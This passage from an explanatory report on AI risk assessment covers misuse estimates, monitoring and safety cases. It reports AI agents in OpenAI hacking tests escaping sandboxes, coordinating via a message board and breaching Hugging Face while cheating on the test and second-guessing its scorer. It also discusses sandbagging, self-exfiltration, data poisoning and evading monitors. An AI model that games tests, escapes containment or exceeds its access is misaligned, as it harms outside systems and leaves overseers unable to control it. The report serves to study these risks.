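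A developer can test for missed cases by having its red team secretly attack the live service and counting how many attacks the monitor finds. It can also compare two separate searches, as ecologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose an automated monitor finds 40 criminal accounts and human investigators, working independently, find 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The investigators found 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30 percent. If their 30 accounts are also 30 percent of all the criminal accounts, there are about 100 in total. The two searches together found 58, so they missed about 42. Both the total and the number missed are higher if the same careful criminals tend to escape both searches.

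The number of accounts a developer bans is hard to interpret without some check on how many its detection methods miss. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and human investigations. If those methods catch 80 percent of such accounts, there were about 1,040 in total. If they catch 10 percent, there were about 8,320. A rise in bans the following year could result from more misuse or from better detection.

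### What a year without harm shows

Suppose a year passes and no one finds a ransomware attack that succeeded because of the model. If harmful events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is e^−λ. That is 67 percent at the original rate of 0.4, and 46 percent at 0.78, the rate when 5 percent of use had no controls. A year with no attacks is quite likely at either rate, so it is only weak evidence about which rate is correct.

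The table shows the results for an assessor who initially considers two rates equally plausible. In the second row, the two rates are one catastrophe per thousand years and one per hundred years.

| Rates compared | Chance of a quiet year at each | Belief in the lower rate after one quiet year | Quiet years needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.78 | 67% and 46% | 59% | about 8 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 99.9% and 99.0% | 50.2% | about 330 |

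The developer will have replaced the model long before eight years have passed. A year without the catastrophe provides almost no information, even though the two rates differ by a factor of ten.

These figures also assume that someone would notice the harm and connect it to the model. In the ransomware example, the same 200 criminals succeed about 20 times a year without help from AI, and that number would typically vary by about four in either direction by chance. An increase of 0.4 would be impossible to see in the total. Investigators would have to trace each attack back to the model and then judge whether it would have failed without the model's help. If they could do this for only half of the extra attacks, a year in which they found none would raise belief in the lower rate from 50 to 55 percent rather than 59.

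### Near misses and precursors

A disaster may require several things to go wrong in turn, and the earlier ones usually happen much more often than the disaster itself. Safety engineers call these earlier events *precursors*. An assessor can count them to correct part of the estimate without waiting for the disaster.

Suppose that a catastrophic attack requires a person to get past the blocking, escape detection and then complete a project at which only 1 in 1,000 succeeds. The developer expects 10 people a year to get past the blocking and one in ten of those to escape detection:

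10 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.001 catastrophes a year

If the first year's logs show that 100 people got past the safeguards rather than 10, the estimate rises to 0.01. A count of 100 would almost never occur by chance if the average were 10, so one year of precursor data can reveal a tenfold error that would take centuries to detect from incident-free years alone.

The project takes place outside the service, so the logs can't correct the last factor, and the 1 in 1,000 remains a judgement. It may also need to change when the first factor does, because 100 people are likely to include more amateurs than 10 would.

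A near miss is evidence about more than one control, because an early control failed and a later one worked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company combines model training, isolation, blocking and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document, OpenAI investigates safeguard failures whether or not they cause harm, and searches for cases of model misbehavior rather than waiting for staff to report them.

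In a near miss during training on 20 September 2026, an AI agent got round a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. An assessor can use these recorded times instead of an assumed response time, although a single case gives little information about how much response times vary.

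The case also shows why it is important to measure the whole response, including the time spent deciding what to do. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If most of the two and a half hours went on deciding what to do, a faster stop would have saved very little time. OpenAI now also halts a job automatically when its monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, which should make more difference in cases like this one.

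### What developers' monitoring has found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The cases closest to the ransomware example involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Several details bear directly on the estimate:

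- After breaking into one software provider, the criminals took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The estimate therefore needs to allow for attacks with hundreds of victims, though the case doesn't show how often they happen.
- An attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks may not help in such a case, because the service sees a legitimate customer.
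- In another attack, the criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An account ban the next day would have come too late to prevent that.

Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer could. If ransomware gangs did the same, they would have a better chance of finishing before anyone intervened, which is the third step in the example. The original estimate assumed that the model helped only with the first step.

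The report is much less useful for estimating how often such cases occur. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. An assessor can use these cases to add a missing pathway or question an assumption, but not to calculate the share of attackers who get past the blocking.

Uplift is also difficult to judge from cases like these. Anthropic considers how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and concludes that individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That may well be right, but investigators see only what an attacker did with the model, whereas an uplift trial also includes a group working without it.

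Anthropic found no misuse involving its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. It says safeguards greatly reduce the help these models can give with harmful cyber tasks. The newest models may also have had less time to attract criminals, or the criminals who used them may have been harder to find, so this finding calls for the same caution as a year without harm.

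In biology, even recognising attempted misuse can be difficult. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. An assessor will therefore overestimate the number of attackers if they count every such request as an attack, or underestimate it if they count none.

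Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models. It has tightened the safeguards on recent models such as Fable 5. A low count of harms from the older models would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the new ones.

Monitoring can sometimes also provide evidence about severity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. The operation was elaborate but seems to have reached fairly small audiences. An assessor who judged the harm by the number of accounts or the quality of the material would probably have overestimated it.

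OpenAI's November account describes its monitoring methods more than its findings. According to 日本時事新聞, the company monitors its leading models in most settings, inside and outside the company. After release, AI agents and human reviewers also search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or attempts to copy a model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine information from several user accounts, which should help against attackers who split a task into harmless-looking pieces. Before release, staff review alerts from the company's own use of a model to see whether its behaviour has changed.

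In its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. That coverage is high, but an assessor can't tell from it what share of the misbehaviour the monitor recognises. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes down an intention to cheat in its reasoning. If the monitors flagged fewer incidents with Astra than with Sol, the reason could be that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

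### Privacy and customers' own systems

A developer can reduce the privacy risk of monitoring by removing names from stored conversations or by deleting the conversations sooner. Removing names may not be enough, since Rao and colleagues cite work showing that the times and details of an AI agent's activities can identify its user. Summaries that group many users are safer, but they may hide the few users whose activity matters.

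Limits on how long logs are kept affect some risks more than others. If an attacker needs 90 days of help and the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, an investigator will never see more than a third of the project at once. The same limit would matter much less for a criminal who needs the model for one evening, provided someone checks the logs before they are deleted.

Many people use a model through another company's product, and that company may hold the logs. Rao and colleagues point out that the developer may not know how people use its model unless that company monitors use and shares the results. Data protection law may prevent the company from sharing personal information without consent, and the developer's own privacy commitments to business customers can also be an obstacle. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with released models, says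 that when a model runs on someone else's servers, monitoring may require close cooperation with the host, including a data-sharing agreement.

Missing logs can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a fifth of the ransomware attackers use customers' systems that the developer can't see, and the developer knows that 18 percent of the others get past the blocking. The share of all attackers who get past could then be anywhere from about 15 percent, if none of the hidden attackers do, to about 35 percent, if all of them do. Collecting more logs from the visible systems wouldn't narrow that range. The developer would need information from its customers, or a contract that requires them to run the same controls and report how well they work.

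### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can monitor its own service, but no one can log all use of the copies. A criminal can run the model on his own computer without any filter and train it further to weaken its refusals.

Some evidence remains, but none of it provides a reliable count of attempts, so the assessor can't update the estimate as in the example of 20 successes out of 100. Download counts show interest in a model, although one download can serve a thousand people and many downloads are never used. Police may find a copy on a suspect's computer. Researchers can look for a model's output online, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* suggests that *watermarks*,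 hidden marks that identify AI output, would help. But Rao and colleagues cite a warning that hostile users may easily remove watermarks from text.

In the ransomware example, publishing the weights would remove both the blocking and the detection. The expected number of extra successes would return to 8 a year, and the expected loss to $16 million. Better backups would still halve the loss to $8 million, because they belong to the victims rather than to the AI service. The increase in risk would be smaller if criminals could already download an equally capable model.

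Publishing the weights also prevents the developer from correcting a mistake. Suppose someone finds a way to use the model that doubles its uplift from 0.04 to 0.08. A developer that offers the model only through its own service can change the filters or withdraw the model. Even if the new method defeated all the controls for a month before the developer withdrew the model, the expected number of extra successes in that month would be about 1.3. With an open-weight model, the expected number would be 16 a year for as long as criminals found the copies useful. The developer could publish a safer version, but no one would have to switch to it.

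An assessor should therefore give more weight to the upper end of the range when a developer plans to publish the weights. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a central estimate slightly below the limit may be good enough for a small, closely monitored release, because the developer can tighten the controls if the first logs are worse than expected. If anyone can download the model, the assessor has to allow for better methods of using it that people may discover later.

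## Which new threats and incidents should reopen an assessment?

In the ransomware example, the assessor might find from the logs that 18 percent of attackers get past the blocking, rather than the estimated 10 percent. The assessor then changes that figure and recalculates. Other evidence shows that harm can happen in a way the estimate leaves out, so there is no existing figure to change.

Suppose companies start using the same model as an agent that writes and runs software for them. About once a year, the agent gets stuck on a task and breaks into another company's network to find what it needs. If the damage averages $2 million, as in a ransomware attack, the expected loss is

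0.4 × $2 million + 1 × $2 million = $2.8 million a year

No criminal takes part in the second pathway, so the expected loss would still be $2 million a year even if the developer banned all 200 criminals.

Bayesian updating can't reveal this pathway, because it only reweights possibilities that are already on the assessor's list. A possibility that isn't on the list effectively has a weight of zero, and it stays at zero whatever happens. Updating may even lead the assessor to blame the wrong step. Suppose investigators trace 1.4 attacks a year to the model instead of 0.4. If the estimate includes only criminals, the assessor might conclude that 35 percent of them get past the blocking, since

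200 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 1.4

The developer would then pay for a better filter on criminal requests, and the agent would go on breaking into networks.

To decide whether an incident calls for new figures or a new pathway, the assessor can try to describe it as an example of an existing pathway, naming who started it, what happened at each step and which control failed. If everything fits, new figures are enough. If the estimate includes no one who could have started the incident, or omits the kind of victim it harmed, the assessor needs a new pathway.

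*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks in which 12 AI companies explain how they manage severe risks. Most frameworks scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more than they promise.

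### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in *sandboxes*, isolated computer environments, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

The assessment of this arrangement depended on several assumptions about isolation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the network controls were supposed to prevent uncontrolled internet access, and that OpenAI had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. Most agents were also meant to stay isolated from one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not monitor every run in which models used tools.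 It had focused on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Evidence against these assumptions appeared weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what this meant |
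| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

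The agents regained internet access on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

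The agents were sharing discoveries and looking for new weaknesses, so they could replace a route that OpenAI had closed. The repairs of early July would have been a reasonable response to one weak control. They corrected part of OpenAI's existing view of the risk, but OpenAI needed to add a pathway in which agents work together against their containment.

OpenAI investigated and found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions elsewhere. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

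The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately and published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the agents also kept going because they were trying to work out how the test's scorer would judge them. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they had found it.

An estimate for this pathway would need different inputs from the ransomware estimate:

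harmful events a year = impossible tasks attempted × chance that an agent attacks an outside system × chance that no control stops it

The number of criminals doesn't appear. A developer could reduce the first factor by removing broken tasks, or the second by training agents to stop and report that they are stuck.

OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An estimate for the public product might therefore have been accurate but almost useless for judging the risk inside the laboratory. When OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. Those flags might not have prevented the attack, however, because staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

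### The controls and pauses that followed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its leading models' work in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that drove most of the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Part of the reason was separate evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability.

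OpenAI redesigned its networks so that a single compromised component would not give a model internet access. It also extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

Perhaps the most useful change is to what staff do when they are unsure. In June, they investigated an alert and left the test running. Under the August rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

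These changes were tested on 20 September when, as described earlier, another agent in training got round a network restriction. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, whereas in July the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they got back onto the internet. The incident was evidence that detection had improved, but also that isolation could still fail. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers.

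How often two layers fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. If each layer fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 percent of the time. If half of each layer's failures come from a mistake that disables both, they fail together about 0.5 percent of the time, or 50 times as often. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new environment. The attacks revealed further ways out of it and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, so OpenAI had reason to keep testing the assumption of independence.

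In November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. It also considers alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend) too unreliable to prevent harm on its own during research. It now trains its leading models offline and combines isolation with monitoring.

Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar incidents in tests that Irregular conducted. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes some cases in which testers told models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models with internet access, so the assessor's assumption of isolation was false from the start.

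### How new evidence can raise severity

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but the immediate consequences were limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. An assessor who recorded only the actual loss might lower the average severity just after learning of a new way for large losses to occur. It is better to estimate the harm the same sequence could have done to other victims, and how likely each outcome is.

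A new pathway to harm may need its own severity estimate. A ransomware gang has some reason to leave its victim able to recover, because it wants a victim who can pay. Without that incentive, an AI agent searching for an answer may damage a system that no criminal would have targeted.

More capable attackers can raise both probability and severity. OpenAI's technical report warns organisations not to assume that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction. Groups of agents can keep working across tasks and combine several weaknesses that look minor separately. In the ransomware example, 99 percent of successful attacks cost $1 million and 1 percent cost $101 million. Suppose that coordinated agents raise the uplift from 0.04 to 0.06, and also raise the share of very costly attacks to 3 percent. The mean loss becomes

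0.97 × $1 million + 0.03 × $101 million = $4 million

and the expected loss, with the original blocking and detection, becomes

200 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.06 × $4 million = $2.4 million a year

An assessor who changed only the probability would get $1.2 million. The chance of at least one $101 million attack in a year rises from about 0.4 to 1.8 percent.

Wider access can also raise the risk, even if the model stays the same. An agent that deletes the wrong files does little harm in a practice folder but may do a great deal in a live database. An agent that can reach more systems also has more opportunities to make a harmful mistake. OpenAI describes the move from isolated research to everyday use by its staff as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI tests the model's alignment, and how easy the model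 is to monitor, before the move.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI systems to take power would. The main steps missing were treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming for a complete takeover. This is a good reason to include a far worse outcome in the severity range, but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. The two missing steps may be much less common than cheating on a test, and the incident provides little evidence about either.

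### The usual triggers

Some changes should reopen an assessment before anyone knows whether the risk has increased:

- A more capable model may complete steps at which the old one failed, or create a risk in a new category. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" level for AI self-improvement.
- New tools or permissions can make the same model more capable and let it do more damage. Stelling and colleagues also mention better *scaffolding*, the software that helps a model plan and use tools, as a reason to update controls when the model hasn't changed.
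- A broken safeguard can invalidate the estimate overnight. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted their refusals.
- A serious incident or near miss shows that a sequence is possible, and may reveal steps that no one had listed.
- A false assumption matters even if no harm has followed. A test environment with an open internet connection is unsafe before any model uses it.
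- A fixed interval catches gradual changes that set off none of the other triggers. OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks.

A developer can plan for a new model or new permissions, so it can finish the reassessment before making the change. Incidents happen without warning, so the developer may need to restrict the model first and reassess the risk afterward. If a published method defeats both ransomware controls, as in the earlier example, the developer has only about five days to block it before the year's expected loss exceeds the limit, and a careful review could easily take longer. Restricting access during the review would prevent many of the attacks, but honest customers would lose a service they need.

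### What the frameworks require

European rules combine capability levels with continuing review. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks continually and report serious incidents promptly. Developers can show compliance by following the EU Code of Practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of company policies, quotes the Code's requirement for measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

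OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these legal duties. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to checking at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The company reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

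The companies' frameworks rely more heavily on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release when a model reaches the "High" level, and also during development when it reaches "Critical". The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* that METR compared uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets these levels by studying the main foreseeable pathways to harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy also matched capability thresholds with required safeguards, but Anthropic has since replaced it. METR found that nine of the 12 company policies it compared covered how often to run evaluations.

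A capability threshold is a sensible trigger for reassessment when a new model arrives, but a broken filter or a new permission may raise the risk without changing the capability score. Thresholds based on foreseeable pathways are also likely to miss unforeseen ones. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review tied to release would have come too late or not at all. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach beyond its existing Preparedness Framework.

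Vague wording can weaken a trigger further. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. A company can then see that a trigger has been met and still decide that no action is required. OpenAI has since proposed a firmer rule for the industry. RBC-Ukraine reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor the model well enough.

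### Tying each assumption to an indicator

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases*, in which the developer ties each assumption in the safety argument to an indicator and reviews the argument when the indicator changes. For the ransomware example, with its limit of $1 million a year, the developer might write:

| Assumption | Indicator | Review if the value exceeds |
|---|---|---|
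| 10% of attackers get past the blocking | Share that gets past in red-team tests and logs | 12.5% |
| 200 criminals a year seek the model's help | Estimated number of criminal users | 250 |
| The uplift is 0.04 | Estimate from benchmarks and trials | 0.05 |
| Both controls cover all use | Share of use with neither control | 1.3% |

Each threshold is the value at which the expected loss reaches the limit if everything else stays the same. Several smaller changes can exceed the limit together. If the first three inputs each rise by 10 percent, none reaches its threshold, but the expected loss becomes

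220 × 0.11 × 0.50 × 0.044 × $2 million ≈ $1.06 million a year

The developer therefore also needs to recalculate the total whenever an indicator changes, or set the individual thresholds lower.

This method might have helped OpenAI in May. If its safety argument had included the claim that agents in these tests cannot reach the internet, the first case of forbidden access would have contradicted it. The team that saw the access would have had a reason to tell whoever was responsible for the argument. But an indicator can only track an assumption someone has written down. If no one had thought to list the assumption that agents wouldn't cooperate, the agents' messages might still have seemed a curiosity. Developers therefore also need open-ended searches for unfamiliar behaviour.

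OpenAI has begun to develop safety cases for training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

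Outside assessors have started to test some of the claims that such a case would need. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will work inside OpenAI. One of the four claims they will examine is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. One confirmed attempt would disprove that claim and give OpenAI a clear reason to revise its assessment, as Anthropic has done with its own rating of misalignment risk. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but objects that the assessors' access is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. This makes them more likely to miss evidence against the claim.

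## How does a developer argue that the risk from misaligned behaviour is low?

The ransomware estimate began with 200 criminals. *Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend. An assessor can't begin with a number of criminals here, because the model itself would start the sequence that leads to harm. There are also no past catastrophes from which to calculate a yearly rate. A developer that believes the risk is low has to argue from the misbehaviour it has seen and the likelihood that it would have noticed anything worse.

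Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind over more than 60 pages. It describes the situation on 15 July 2026 and focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

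The danger that Anthropic considers is mostly indirect. A model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it could alter the results of safety research, and the company might then release a dangerous successor that it believed to be safe. Anthropic lists eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

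- **Safety research.** A model could put in less than its full effort across safety work in general, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, or it could undermine particular projects.
- **Later models.** It could leave hidden weaknesses in code that would help a future misaligned model, or poison the data that trains one.
- **Escape from control.** It could copy itself to outside computers and run there, or keep running inside the company without permission.
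- **Other institutions.** It could undermine research at other large AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

### Three factors for each kind of misalignment

Anthropic wants to estimate the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned work by the two models. "Unmitigated" here means harm that the controls fail to stop, so the estimate is of residual risk. An engineer might take "unmitigated" to mean the risk with no controls at all.

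Anthropic first sets aside two parts of the total, which it considers separately: harm through pathways that aren't on the list, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. It divides the rest into three kinds of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is bad behaviour that people have already observed in the models. *Unknown severe pervasive* misalignment is serious, has escaped notice and would show up across a wide range of inputs. *Unknown severe context-dependent* misalignment is equally serious but appears only with particular inputs. For each kind, the calculation has the same form:

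risk = chance that it exists × harm expected if nothing stops it × chance that nothing stops it

The numbered claims in Anthropic's argument supply ratings for these factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
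| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low together with the harm (Claim 4) | Low together with the chance that it exists (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Invented figures make it easier to see how the pieces combine. Let the harm be the chance of an eventual catastrophe if nothing intervenes:

| Kind | Exists | Harm | Not stopped | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
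| Unknown, context-dependent | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.005% |

The total is about 0.115 percent, and most of it comes from pervasive misalignment, even though it is the least likely kind to exist. With these figures, halving the chance that known misbehaviour gets past the controls would hardly change the total. Better evidence on whether pervasive misalignment exists would be more useful.

### What supports the ratings

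Claim 2 concerns known misalignment, which is the easiest kind to study, and depends on records of what the models have done. Anthropic finds some of the models' behaviour concerning but not catastrophic, and sees no sign that they have aims beyond doing well at the task. It found no evidence of covert misbehaviour, though it accepts that sandbagging is hard to detect. It had not yet reviewed the records of an incident involving Mythos 5 during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

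The models' apparent motive is somewhat reassuring, because a model that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to keep working against its developer afterwards. But this motive doesn't limit the damage a model does during the task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, where the agents were also trying to do well on a test.

Claim 3 concerns misalignment that nobody has seen, so Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

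- **Earlier models.** Anthropic trained them in similar ways and found no severe pervasive misalignment in them. It infers that such misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones.
- **Deliberately bad training.** Researchers have trained models to be pervasively misaligned and succeeded, but the resulting behaviour wasn't subtle. Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would go so far wrong, though it became less confident of this after the Hugging Face incident.
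- **The actual training.** A model that behaves badly in use would very probably have shown something similar in training.
- **The alignment assessment.** This is Anthropic's set of tests and reviews for misaligned behaviour. The company believes that it gives misalignment many chances to appear, and that evaluation awareness would not defeat it.

Anthropic's wording is "unlikely" for the first and last of these four and "somewhat unlikely" for the middle two, but it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion if they are independent. These four are only partly independent, because each relies partly on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed any serious misalignment.

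Another weakness of the argument from earlier models, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models become larger. A new model may therefore differ from its predecessors in ways that affect the risk, even after similar training.

Anthropic's case for Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, is similar to its case for Claim 3 but weaker, because a model that misbehaves only in rare situations may never encounter one during testing. Anthropic therefore adds that a model would have to get many things right in sequence to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and it judges that current models can't yet do this.

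That argument will weaken as models improve, and the developer needs tests that show when it no longer holds. Worryingly, Anthropic says in the August report, as quoted by Axios, that it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in ability.

### How monitoring enters the argument

Claim 5 covers the last factor, the chance that nothing stops the harm, for both known and context-dependent misalignment. It relies most heavily on monitoring. For harm that Anthropic could still reverse, the reasoning is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, and many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors. Anthropic would probably detect at least one of them and could then prevent the harm.

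Suppose a model makes five attempts, monitoring covers 80 percent of the places where they could occur, and a monitor recognises half of the attempts it sees. Each attempt then has a 60 percent chance of escaping notice. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five escape is

0.60⁵ ≈ 0.08

If staff can stop the harm 98 percent of the time once they have detected an attempt, the chance that nothing stops it is about 10 percent, the figure in the table. But if the five attempts are so alike that the monitor catches either all of them or none, the chance that all five escape is 60 percent, the same as for a single attempt, and the chance that nothing stops the harm rises to about 61 percent.

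Repetition also helps less when the first success can't be undone. If a model has already copied itself to an outside computer, catching its next attempt won't remove that copy. Anthropic therefore makes a separate case for irreversible harms, mainly a model escaping to outside computers or running without authorisation inside the company, and argues that it would probably stop these before they led to catastrophe.

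Diffuse sandbagging, where a model is slightly less helpful than it could be, needs a separate argument because there is no single action for a monitor to catch. Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and could still be detected. It expects less risk from customers' use of its models than from its own, because it believes customers use them less and more conservatively.

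Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to stop the harm from pervasive misalignment (Claim 6). A model that works against its developer everywhere could also interfere with the work that keeps the controls running. Anthropic's case that this risk is low therefore depends mainly on Claim 3, that pervasive misalignment doesn't exist, with the controls as a weaker backup.

The two parts that Anthropic set aside at the beginning have less support. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic has thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways, but no test can show that the list is complete. It doesn't include breaking into an ordinary company to finish a task, which Claude models did in 2026. The omission is defensible because the list is limited to routes to catastrophe, but it means that a low rating on all eight pathways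 doesn't cover lesser harms.

Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that planting it without detection would be difficult, and that few people would want to, because a catastrophe would be against their own interests. The argument about motive seems weaker, because someone who wanted a model secretly loyal to them could cause a catastrophe without intending one.

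### Could a model misbehave covertly?

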